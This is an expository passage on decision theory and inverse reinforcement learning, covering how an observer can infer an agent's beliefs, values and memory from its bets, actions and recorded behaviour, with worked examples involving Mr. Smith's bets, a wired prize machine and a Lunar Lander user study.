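Choosing the explanation with constant values as the more natural one doesn't always settle the matter, because it isn't always clear which values are constant. Baccelli gives an example with exchange rates, in the style of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose a franc buys one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. An agent paid in dollars is indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it. An observer who assumes that a dollar has constant worth infers that the agent gives the event a probability of 1/2. A second observer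 offers the same bets in francs and finds that the agent prefers to bet against the event, because a franc buys twice as many dollars if the event doesn't happen. This observer assumes that a franc has constant worth and infers a probability of 1/3. Although the observers agree about everything the agent would choose, they infer different probabilities because they disagree about which currency has constant worth.

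Whether a policy passes the coherence task depends on which facts about the final state can affect the final values $u$. So far, the final state has recorded only which prize the agent gets. But a real machine is still straight or crossed after it delivers the prize, so a full description of the final state includes the wiring. If $u$ may depend on the wiring, the task becomes easier to pass. Always pulling left at an open panel was incoherent when $u$ depended only on the prize, but it is now the best policy for an agent that wants A from straight machines and B from crossed ones.

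### Mr. Smith's bets

The standard example in this literature comes from the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) works through four ways in which her death might change what money is worth to him.

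Suppose a man thinks the woman he loves is equally likely to live or die, and he would enjoy everything half as much without her. A dollar is then worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.5 if she dies. Multiplying these values by their probabilities gives 0.5 and 0.25, so Savage's method gives her a survival probability of 2/3. If he would be so devastated by her death that money meant nothing to him, he would never give up anything for a bet that she dies, and the method would give a survival probability of 1. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so an observer cannot detect the mistake from them.

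The other two cases do produce a warning. Suppose he again thinks the chances are even, but would become more cautious after her death, so that $x$ dollars would then be worth $\sqrt{x}$ instead of $x$. He chooses between a bet on her death and a bet that pays only if she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw. The second bet has a probability of 0.1 of paying. For a prize of \$100, it is worth $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ and the bet on her death only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. For a prize of \$9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he reverses his choice. This violates P4, and the observer can't even rank the events by probability. In the last case, Mr. Smith would turn to a life of prayer after his wife's death and regard money as a burden. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which violates P3.

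Savage replied that the example misdescribes the consequences. The possible consequences for Mr. Smith are "\$50 and his wife is alive" and "\$50 and his wife is dead", rather than \$50 alone, and each can have a fixed worth. In the machine example, "A from a straight machine" and "A from a crossed machine" would likewise be two different prizes.

Baccelli raises two objections to the reply that each consequence should include the state. First, Savage's theorem needs the agent to rank acts that yield the same consequence in every state, and one of these acts would deliver "\$50 and his wife is alive" in a state where she has died. Second, if every consequence includes the state, then by definition no consequence varies in worth from one state to another, so P3 and P4 can't rule anything out. The reply has the same weakness as letting final values depend on the agent's whole history.

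### Fixing a yardstick or imagining other odds

The simplest solution is to restrict what values may depend on. An observer who assumes that the wiring doesn't affect the worth of the prizes can use the ticket method. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that state independence, which Anscombe and Aumann impose, greatly limits the situations to which their model applies. People who buy health insurance, for instance, may well value money differently when they are ill.

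A weaker restriction is enough, though. The observer needs only one good, say a coin, whose worth doesn't depend on the wiring. The agent's choices between a ticket for the coin and a bet that pays the coin if the wiring is straight then reveal $p$. The undecided agent switches at 0.5 on these bets and at 0.7 on bets for A, so the observer can infer that A matters more to it under straight wiring. This is reasonable if the observer has some independent reason to believe that the coin's worth is unaffected by the wiring. The observer can't get that reason from the choices themselves, as the example of dollars and francs shows.

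One can also ask the agent to imagine different odds. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over states. Suppose the two agents at the machine imagine that the wiring is equally likely to be straight or crossed. The confident agent is now indifferent between the levers, while the undecided agent still pulls left.

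But the observer has to trust that the agents reason with the imagined odds. If an agent had equal value differences but couldn't put aside its belief of 0.7, it would still pull left too. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this system doesn't guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical distribution. The paper instead endorses Karni and Schmeidler's system, which does.

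In Karni and Schmeidler's system, the agent also compares lotteries over combinations of states and prizes. If B is worth 0 to the undecided agent under both wirings, the agent would be indifferent between "A from a crossed machine" and a 3/7 chance of A from a straight machine, with B otherwise. So A's advantage over B is 7/3 times as large under straight wiring. The products 0.7 and 0.3 are in the same ratio, so dividing each by the corresponding advantage gives equal numbers, and hence a probability of 0.5 for each wiring. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises this result. It links the two kinds of preference mainly by requiring them to agree within each state.

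An observer can't watch anyone make these comparisons. Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between \$100 with his wife alive and \$0 with his wife dead. Baccelli accepts this and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, at least if the agent can't influence the events. Even then, if Mr. Smith would be indifferent to all sums of money after his wife's death, an observer can't learn from his bets how probable he thinks her death is. Asking him directly would be simpler, but the observer would then rely on what he says about his beliefs instead of what he does.

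An observer who only wants to predict bets on a fixed machine needs only the products. Separating beliefs from values matters to someone who wants to use the agent's belief, as Mrs. Smith might if her husband were a surgeon. It also matters to anyone designing incentives. Grant and Karni warn that a contract based on the wrong probabilities and utilities can lead an agent to act against the interests of the person who wrote it. In such cases the agent's actions may affect which event occurs, and these actions offer another way to separate beliefs from values.

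### Actions that change the wiring

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to learn an agent's beliefs from situations in which it can influence the event in question. Suppose the closed machine has a switch that swaps straight and crossed wiring. After pressing it, the confident agent assigns probability 0.3 to straight wiring, so it pulls right. The undecided agent remains at even odds and still cares more about getting A from a straight machine, so it pulls left. Their choices after pressing the switch therefore distinguish the two agents, which no ticket or mechanic could do.

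In this example the observer knows that both agents understand the switch. We can drop that assumption if the agent also chooses between actions, including leaving the machine alone. Let two actions make the probability of straight wiring $p_1$ and $p_2$, in the agent's opinion. A rival explanation multiplies the value differences by $w_s$ under straight wiring and by $w_c$ under crossed wiring. To preserve the products, it must assign probabilities $p_i/w_s$ and $(1-p_i)/w_c$ to the two wirings after action $i$. Probabilities sum to 1, so

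$$\frac{p_1}{w_s} + \frac{1-p_1}{w_c} = 1, \qquad \frac{p_2}{w_s} + \frac{1-p_2}{w_c} = 1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$(p_1-p_2)\left(\frac{1}{w_s} - \frac{1}{w_c}\right) = 0.$$

If $p_1 \ne p_2$, then $w_s = w_c$, and either of the original equations makes both equal to 1, so no rescaling is possible. With only one action, there is only one equation, and it has many solutions. For $p_1=0.7$, one solution is $w_s=1.4$ and $w_c=0.6$. Adding the switch, with $p_2=0.3$, rules out that solution because the probability of crossed wiring would have to be $0.7/0.6$, which is more than 1.

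The argument requires the products to stay the same for both actions, apart from a common factor that only changes the unit of value. This is justified because the agent compares bets across the two actions, so their values must be on one scale. If the observer saw only which bets the agent preferred after each action, the products for each action could have their own scale, and any ratio of $w_s$ to $w_c$ would fit unless the observer knew what the actions did.

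A mechanic's report also changes the agent's probability, but it doesn't help in the same way. The agent can't choose what the mechanic will say, and its probabilities after the possible reports always average to its probability before the report, whereas an action can change that average.

Actions also reveal preferences that don't affect choices between ordinary bets. Mr. Smith wants his wife to live whatever happens to his money, but this preference adds the same amount to the value of every bet and so never affects which one he takes. Likewise, an agent might like straight machines for their own sake. If the agent is certain to get A and still gives something up to make straight wiring more likely, then A is worth more to it from a straight machine. The observer can repeat this test with B to learn how the value of each prize depends on the wiring.

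The equations exclude a rescaling only if the action changes the agent's probability. Swapping the wiring leaves the undecided agent's odds even. Its choices therefore also fit an agent that has $p=0.7$ and equal value differences and believes the switch is disconnected. An observer who can't rule out this second agent needs a different action, such as a repair that makes straight wiring certain.

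With more hidden states, the agent must be able to influence them in more ways to rule out rescaling. Baccelli proves in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that no rescaling is possible if the agent can bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states. Distributions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For two states, any two different distributions meet this condition.

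Drèze and Aldo Rustichini described the requirement as a belief that one can influence the probability of every state. That isn't enough, as Baccelli shows with a three-state counterexample. In a similar example from his other 2019 paper, an agent can choose among three distributions:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second action | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
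| Third action | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

Each state's probability varies, but state 3 is always three times as probable as state 1. The agent would therefore make the same choices if it considered these two states equally probable and valued everything half as much in state 1 and one and a half times as much in state 3.

### What influence leaves unsettled

The algebra assumes that the worth of a prize doesn't depend on which action the agent took. An agent that values a prize more because it repaired the machine itself would break this assumption. Baccelli notes that if utility may vary with both the state and the action, the problem of separating beliefs from values returns for each action separately. His proof also assumes that all actions take equal effort. This simplifies the mathematics, but real repairs often take extra effort, and an agent may decline one for that reason alone.

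An observer can also go wrong when the agent has unobserved influence over the event it bets on. Drèze's example is an archer who is offered money if he misses the target. He will miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet doesn't show how skilled he is. Suppose the confident agent can secretly press the switch before the observer checks the wiring. If it bets on straight wiring, it leaves the switch alone and wins with probability 0.7. If it bets on crossed wiring, it presses the switch and wins with the same probability. The ticket method therefore gives 0.7 for both events. These probabilities add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

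A more philosophical objection is that this method finds what the agent believes given each of its actions, whereas the observer wanted to know what it believes about the world. Baccelli argues that this replaces one identification problem with another, at least where the actions are hidden. The objection is weaker in the machine's case, because one of the actions is to leave the machine alone. If the observer can see when the agent does that, the probability that goes with it is the belief the observer wanted.

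Drèze and Rustichini accept that the method is useless for events the agent can't influence, such as the weather. In their survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, they suggest using hypothetical preferences for such events. Baccelli points out that influence isn't strictly necessary if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. For example, a very cautious agent might consider a set of probability distributions and judge each bet by the worst of them. The distribution it uses then varies from bet to bet, much as if its actions had changed the probabilities, and the same algebra can apply. But a coherent policy maximises expected value for a single starting belief, so this exception doesn't cover it. It doesn't cover Mr. Smith either, if he maximises expected utility and can't affect the operation. No number of bets will reveal what he thinks of his wife's chances unless the observer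 already knows how her death would change what money is worth to him.

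## Inferring beliefs, values and memory from a policy

An observer may never be able to tell from Mr. Smith's bets what he thinks of his wife's chances, but can still check whether the bets make sense. In the coherence task, the observer has to find one combination of beliefs and values that fits the policy, or show that none exists. It doesn't matter if several combinations fit equally well. The difficulty of the task depends on what the observer already knows.

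### Testing a policy with inequalities

Suppose the observer knows every probability, including the agent's starting belief, and the agent has perfect recall. Write $\Pr(s \mid h,a,\pi)$ for the probability of ending in state $s$ if an agent with history $h$ takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The policy's own choice at $h$, written $\pi(h)$, is good enough if

$$\sum_s \big[\Pr(s \mid h,\pi(h),\pi) - \Pr(s \mid h,a,\pi)\big]\,u(s) \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

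The observer can calculate the numbers in brackets, so these are linear inequalities in the final values. If they hold at every history, the policy is optimal, because an agent with perfect recall can check its policy one decision at a time. The observer can use linear programming to find values that satisfy the inequalities or prove that there are none. The inequalities always hold when all the final values are equal, so the observer has to exclude that solution. One way is to fix the value of one final state at 0 and look for a solution in which some other final state is worth 1 or −1. With three prizes, this takes four linear programs.

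This test is slightly too strict, because it requires good choices even at histories that the agent never reaches under its policy. In this task, how good a policy is depends only on its expected value from the starting belief. To test exactly that, the observer can add an unknown $V(h)$ for every history. At the last step, $V(h)$ is the expected final value, and at earlier steps it must be at least as high as the value of each action, calculated from the $V$s one step later. The $V$ at the start is then at least as high as the value of the best policy. If it can also equal the value of the agent's policy, that policy is optimal. These conditions are also linear, but there are many of them. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million ten-step histories.

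Now suppose the starting belief is unknown. A mechanic who is right 80% of the time reports on the closed machine, and the agent pulls left after "straight" and right after "crossed". Let $p$ be the agent's starting probability of straight wiring, and let $d = u(A)-u(B)$. The two choices are optimal if

$$\text{after "straight":}\quad (p-0.2)\,d \ge 0, \qquad\qquad \text{after "crossed":}\quad (0.8-p)\,d \ge 0.$$

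Each inequality now contains the product of the two unknowns, $d$ and $p$. If $d$ is positive, both hold when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If $d$ is negative, $p$ would have to be at most 0.2 and at least 0.8, which is impossible. An agent that follows the mechanic therefore wants A or is indifferent, which we could not infer from a single pull without a report.

The observer can draw this conclusion only because the mechanic's accuracy is known. If the agent may think that the mechanic is right with any probability $r$, the inequalities become

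$$(p+r-1)\,d \ge 0, \qquad\qquad (r-p)\,d \ge 0.$$

These inequalities also hold for $p=0.5$, $r=0.2$ and $d=-1$, which describe an agent that wants B and thinks the mechanic is usually wrong. In longer problems, unknown transition and observation probabilities also multiply one another, which produces polynomial inequalities of higher degree.

Inequalities containing products of unknowns are harder to solve than linear ones because their solutions can lie in separate regions. If the agent pulls left after both reports, it may want A and have $p \ge 0.8$, or it may want B and have $p \le 0.2$. The two regions connect only where the agent values A and B equally, so a search that starts in one may never find the other. When the agent's belief is a single number, the observer can try many values of $p$ and solve a linear program for each. This isn't feasible with ten unknown yes-or-no facts,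 because the belief then has 1,023 free numbers.

Every belief in the inequalities must follow by Bayes' rule from one starting belief and one model of the environment. Treating the belief at each history as a separate unknown would be easier, but then nearly any policy would satisfy them, as the example of the two mechanics showed. In *a simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth calls the search for probabilities as well as values "a whole additional dimension to the problem".

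### An agent that every signal moves the same way

Bayes' rule can expose some policies even when the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent thinks its information is. Suppose an agent at the closed machine pulls left if it gets no signal about the wiring, but pulls right after every possible signal. Let $p_o$ be its probability of straight wiring after signal $o$. By the law of total probability, these beliefs average to the one before the signal:

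$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,p_o = p.$$

Pulling left without a signal requires $(2p-1)\,d \ge 0$, and pulling right after signal $o$ requires $(2p_o-1)\,d \le 0$. Averaging the second condition over all signals gives

$$(2p-1)\,d = \sum_o \Pr(o)\,(2p_o-1)\,d \;\le\; 0.$$

Since $(2p-1)\,d$ is neither negative nor positive, it is zero. None of the terms in the sum is positive, so each is zero too. Therefore, either $u(A)=u(B)$, or every signal leaves the agent's belief at 1/2.

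For example, an agent that starts with a belief of 0.7 moves to about 0.90 or 0.37 after the mechanic's report. Other signals could lead to different beliefs, but they can't all be below 0.5 if their average is 0.7. The reasoning is the same as in Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would choose an act if an event happened, and also if it didn't, should choose the act without knowing whether the event will happen.

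The result holds even if the prizes' worth depends on the wiring. If A is worth $d_s$ more than B under straight wiring and $d_c$ more under crossed wiring, the agent compares the levers by $p\,d_s - (1-p)\,d_c$, which averages over signals in the same way. The agent must then be indifferent between the levers after every signal.

The observer needs to know what the agent infers from silence. If the mechanic speaks only when the wiring is crossed, silence means that the wiring is straight, and the policy is the best one for an agent that wants A. The policy also makes sense if the agent believes that mechanics always swap the wires while inspecting them. The calculation therefore applies only if a signal doesn't change the wiring and the agent's chance of getting a signal doesn't depend on the wiring.

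This example shows what a coherence test can look like when the state is hidden. It covers only one pull and two prizes, and it doesn't establish in general which policies pass.

### Memory as a third unknown

So far the agent has remembered the mechanic's report. Now suppose that it hears the report outside, may forget it on the way to the levers, and always pulls left. If it remembers the report, it may want A and be confident that the wiring is straight ($p \ge 0.8$), want B and be equally confident that the wiring is crossed, or be indifferent between the prizes. But if it has forgotten the report, pulling left is optimal for any agent that wants A and has $p \ge 0.5$. An observer who knows that the agent wants A but wrongly assumes that it remembers will infer that $p$ is at least 0.8, when it could be 0.7.

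The observer can tell these explanations apart by changing the situation. One change is to offer the agent a straight choice between A and B. Another is to pin the mechanic's report to the machine, where the agent can read it while choosing a lever:

| Agent that always pulls left | Choice between A and B | Lever when a "crossed" report is pinned up |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A, $p=0.9$, remembers | A | Left |
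| Indifferent between A and B | Either | Either |
| Wants A, $p=0.7$, forgets | A | Right |

An agent's choices show the minimum it must remember. If it consistently takes different actions after two histories that end in the same observation, some part of it must record the difference. It may remember more than its choices show, because it may have no reason to act on some of what it remembers.

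If the observer can assume any lapse of memory, even very odd behaviour can pass the test. Recall the agent that hears two mechanics and pulls left if they agree and right if they disagree. With perfect recall and a known accuracy of 80%, this policy is incoherent. But suppose the agent remembers only whether the reports agreed. They agree with probability $0.64+0.04=0.68$ under either wiring, so this memory carries no information about the wiring. If the agent wants A and starts at even odds, it gets A with probability 0.5 whichever way it pulls, so the policy is optimal. An observer therefore needs evidence about memory that is independent of the policy's apparent mistakes.

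### What competence implies about an agent's model

If the observer knows the agent's goal, the agent's performance is one source of evidence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence to recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy and a set of goals. The paper contrasts this problem with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. The coherence task is harder than all three because both the model and the goal may be unknown.

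Their agent accepts goals as inputs, so the observer can assign it a goal and watch what it does. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

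The observer uses goals that make the agent bet on its own results. Suppose a lever yields A with an unknown probability. The agent has to commit in advance to getting A at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or to getting it more than $k$ times. If the probability is 0.7, "more than $k$" is the better choice for every $k$ up to 6, and "at most $k$" is better from 7 upwards. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of about 0.7. More pulls make the estimate more precise. Theorem 1 is that, for any transition probability $P$, the observer can construct an estimate $\hat P$ with

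$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. In contrast, Theorem 2 shows that an agent optimal only for goals about the next state reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random trajectories of different lengths, repeating the training ten times with new data. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell at the predicted rate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

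The theorem recovers the true transition probabilities, which a competent agent must have taken into account. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers a mistaken agent's beliefs instead, if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model. In both cases, the agent has to pursue the goals that the observer assigns.

Their proof requires the agent to see the full state and to choose without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions, as long as $\delta$ is below 1/2. The goals may then refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. In Cifuentes's proof, the agent's first move is a bet, and it then acts at random, because with no time limit it will eventually make all the required attempts. It only needs to know which side of the bet is more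 likely to win.

Cifuentes finds the result somewhat counterintuitive because it applies even if every state looks the same. He adds that it may fail if delays reduce the agent's reward. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the hidden transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which of these probabilities an observer could still recover.

### Bets on what the agent will observe

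Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore asks what an observer can learn from an agent's bets about future observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a success, such as "pull left, receive A". After a given history, the agent bets for or against success. The environment then carries out the actions, and the bet does not affect what happens. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible. The agent may choose at random. Only its average regret matters, so it can do badly on some bets.

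Bets at even odds aren't enough to recover the agent's probabilities, even if it bets perfectly. Nayebi proves this in Proposition 1 with a pair of environments that resemble the closed machine. The first observation is always the same. Whatever the agent does, the later observations are all 0 with probability $r$ and all 1 otherwise. If $r$ is above 1/2, the agent should bet on any test that a run of 0s would pass and against all other tests. These bets are the same for $r=0.6$ and $r=0.9$, so the two environments can't be told apart from any number of them.

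Theorem 3 shows that bets at several thresholds do reveal the probability. At each threshold $\lambda$, the agent chooses between winning if the test succeeds and winning a separate lottery with probability $\lambda$, much like the tickets in the previous section. The observer uses $K$ evenly spaced thresholds, $\lambda_k = (k-\tfrac12)/K$, and records the probability $q_k$ with which the agent picks the test at each one. The estimate is the average of these numbers:

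$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \;\le\; 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over thresholds, tests and histories.

For the closed machine, the test "pull left, receive A" has probability 0.7. With $K=10$, the thresholds are $0.05, 0.15, \ldots, 0.95$. A perfect agent picks the test at the seven thresholds up to 0.65 and the lottery at the other three, so the estimate is $7/10 = 0.7$. Any probability between 0.65 and 0.75 would give the same estimate, which is consistent with the bound's error limit of $1/(2K) = 0.05$ for an agent with no regret. With one threshold, the limit is 0.5, and the observer learns only which side of 1/2 the probability is on.

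Small mistakes weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the agent also picks the lottery at 0.65. Its chance of winning that bet falls from 0.7 to 0.65, a regret of about 7%. This is only 0.7% averaged over the ten bets, but the estimate drops to 0.6. If the average regret is 1%, the bound allows a typical error of $\sqrt{0.02+0.0025} = 0.15$. Adding more thresholds can't reduce this below about 0.14.

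The method also assumes that the agent is trying to win and that winning is worth the same however it happens. The observer must be able to offer many bets at the same history, which is easier with a program it can reset than with a person who remembers the earlier questions. Because Nayebi measures regret using the true probabilities, the guarantee weakens if the agent's beliefs are wrong. The switching point still shows what such an agent believes if it bets sensibly given those beliefs.

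Theorem 5 uses even-odds bets to draw conclusions about memory. Take pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and suppose that for some test the probability of success is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet the same way after both, so it is wrong at least part of the time. If $q$ is the probability that a randomly drawn pair and test are of this kind and the agent's memory merges the pair, then

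$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; \frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For example, suppose the agent hears the mechanic's report and then stands at the closed panel, with a starting probability of 0.7. "Pull left, receive A" has probability 0.90 after "straight" and 0.37 after "crossed", so $\gamma$ is about 0.13, the smaller of the two distances from 1/2. If the observer always compares these two histories on this test, $q$ is 1 for an agent that forgets the report, and its average regret is at least 0.21. Always betting on A has exactly this regret, because it is optimal after "straight" and loses 42% of the achievable success rate after "crossed". An agent with an average regret below 0.21 must therefore remember something about the report.

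High regret doesn't show that an agent has forgotten something, because it may also come from false beliefs or from not caring about the bets. Low regret doesn't show that the agent remembers everything, either. If an event has probability 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the correct even-odds bet is the same after both, so an even-odds test gives the agent no reason to distinguish them.

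The theorem also doesn't cover external memory. If the agent lit a lamp to record the report, the two histories would end in different observations, and the agent could bet well without retaining anything itself. To measure internal memory, an observer should therefore make sure the surroundings look the same in both cases.

Nayebi shows that, under stronger assumptions, two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests have the same memory up to a change of labels. The result holds only if neither agent retains more than the tests require, which an observer can't establish from the bets.

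### Learning from recorded behaviour

Often an observer can't offer bets and has only a record of what the agent did. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent, called the expert, sees the whole state. In 2011, Choi and Kim extended the approach to POMDPs. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their learner gets either the expert's whole policy, as a map from beliefs to actions, or the expert's starting belief and a record of its observations and actions. In the second case, a learner with a model of the environment can reconstruct what the expert believed at every step. Only the rewards are then unknown, as in the linear inequalities above.

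Learning from a policy is the simpler of the two problems, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). Because of the computation required, Choi and Kim demonstrated their methods only on relatively simple benchmark problems.

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) handles problems with tens of thousands of states by giving the learner part of the goal, written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach the target". This reduces the data the learner needs and helps compensate for differences between its information and the expert's. In several examples, some in a detailed simulator, the learner found rewards and policies that completed the task and resembled the expert's behaviour. The approach helps only if the observer already knows roughly what the agent is trying to do.

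Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study the opposite case, where the goal is known and the agent may be wrong about the effects of its actions. Their observer knows the rewards on a set of training tasks and the real dynamics of the environment. The agent sees the state, so the observer only has to infer the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. They assume that the agent more often chooses actions it believes are better, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ according to the agent's beliefs. Their algorithm looks for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most likely.

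A single task isn't enough to infer an agent's beliefs, because the observer could always explain its actions by assuming it believes that every action leads straight to the best possible state. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using several tasks that share the same dynamics, so that one set of beliefs has to explain different behaviour for different goals. They also try restricting the agent's beliefs to outcomes that some action can really produce. In simulations, where they knew the agent's true beliefs, more training tasks made the estimates more accurate, and the restriction helped when those beliefs were close to reality.

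Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, and the observer knew which one the player was aiming for. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. A model of the game that ran more slowly than the real one best explained their actions. The researchers used this model to work out where each player expected to go next, and replaced the player's action with one that would lead there in the real game.

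With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players increased their rate from 18 actions a minute to 84.

These results show that the inferred model is useful, but the players may not have believed it. Someone with slow reactions may play as though the game were slow while knowing that it isn't. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

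Inferring the rewards at the same time as the beliefs is much harder. Reddy and colleagues report that, without known rewards, their algorithm usually can't find the right beliefs. In a simulated grid world, learning both together did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method, which first learns the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

A Bayesian observer can at least write down the joint problem. According to *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the probability of a goal $g$ and a sequence of beliefs $b_0,\dots,b_T$, given the agent's actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, is proportional to

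$$P(g)\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_T} P(b_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(b_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t-1})\,P(a_t \mid g, b_{t-1}).$$

The factors describe how likely the goal is in advance, how the world changes, how the agent's beliefs depend on the state, and how likely each action is for an agent with that goal and belief. To make the calculation manageable, the paper assumes that the agent knows the state perfectly. The observer therefore only has to consider combinations of goals and initial states, and gives more weight to those that make the observed actions likely.

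The formula gives an answer even when the choices alone do not determine one, but that answer then comes from the observer's prior. For example, the two equally confident agents both always pull left, one because it wants A and the other because it wants B. If the observer initially thinks the first type is nine times as common as the second, they will still think so after watching a thousand pulls.

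Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, also infer beliefs and rewards together, to understand how brains represent them. They assume that the agent takes the best actions for its own rewards, given its own understanding of the task. Their method, inverse rational control, looks for the internal model and reward function that make the agent's behaviour most likely. It also yields the beliefs the agent should hold from moment to moment if that model is correct.

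Pitkow and colleagues tested the method on an artificial neural network that they had trained on a foraging task. Pitkow reports that they inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and identified the neural activity that implemented them. This is a useful check because it compares the inferred beliefs with something other than the behaviour used to infer them. It doesn't establish how well the method works on animals. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to tasks in which the state varies continuously.

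Maximum likelihood can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Richer tasks may separate them, as the mechanic of known accuracy did, but whether they do depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's information.

### Reading beliefs off a physical system

If the observer can look inside the agent, its memory is no longer unknown. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo consider this case in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (2022), where they ask when a physical system has beliefs and goals. They use an interpretation map, which assigns a belief about hidden states to each internal state of the system. As the system receives inputs, the assigned beliefs must change consistently with Bayes' rule. If the system's actions are also optimal for those beliefs in some POMDP, they say it can be interpreted as solving that POMDP. They define an agent as a system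 together with such an interpretation. The observer knows how the system works but must supply the hidden states, the probabilities and the rewards.

The two-node controller for repeated pulls shows how strange such an interpretation can be. The controller pulls left in one node and right in the other, and switches whenever it gets B. Suppose it wants A, and each node has one belief. If the left lever yields A, this proves that the wiring is straight, but the controller stays in the "left" node and so keeps the same belief. This is only possible if it was already certain of straight wiring. By the same reasoning, it must be certain of crossed wiring in the "right" node. Getting B then contradicts its belief, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event with probability zero, so the controller may switch nodes. On this interpretation, the controller is always certain about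 the wiring and sometimes wrong. Yet the same controller is optimal for an agent that starts with a belief of 0.7 and remembers everything.
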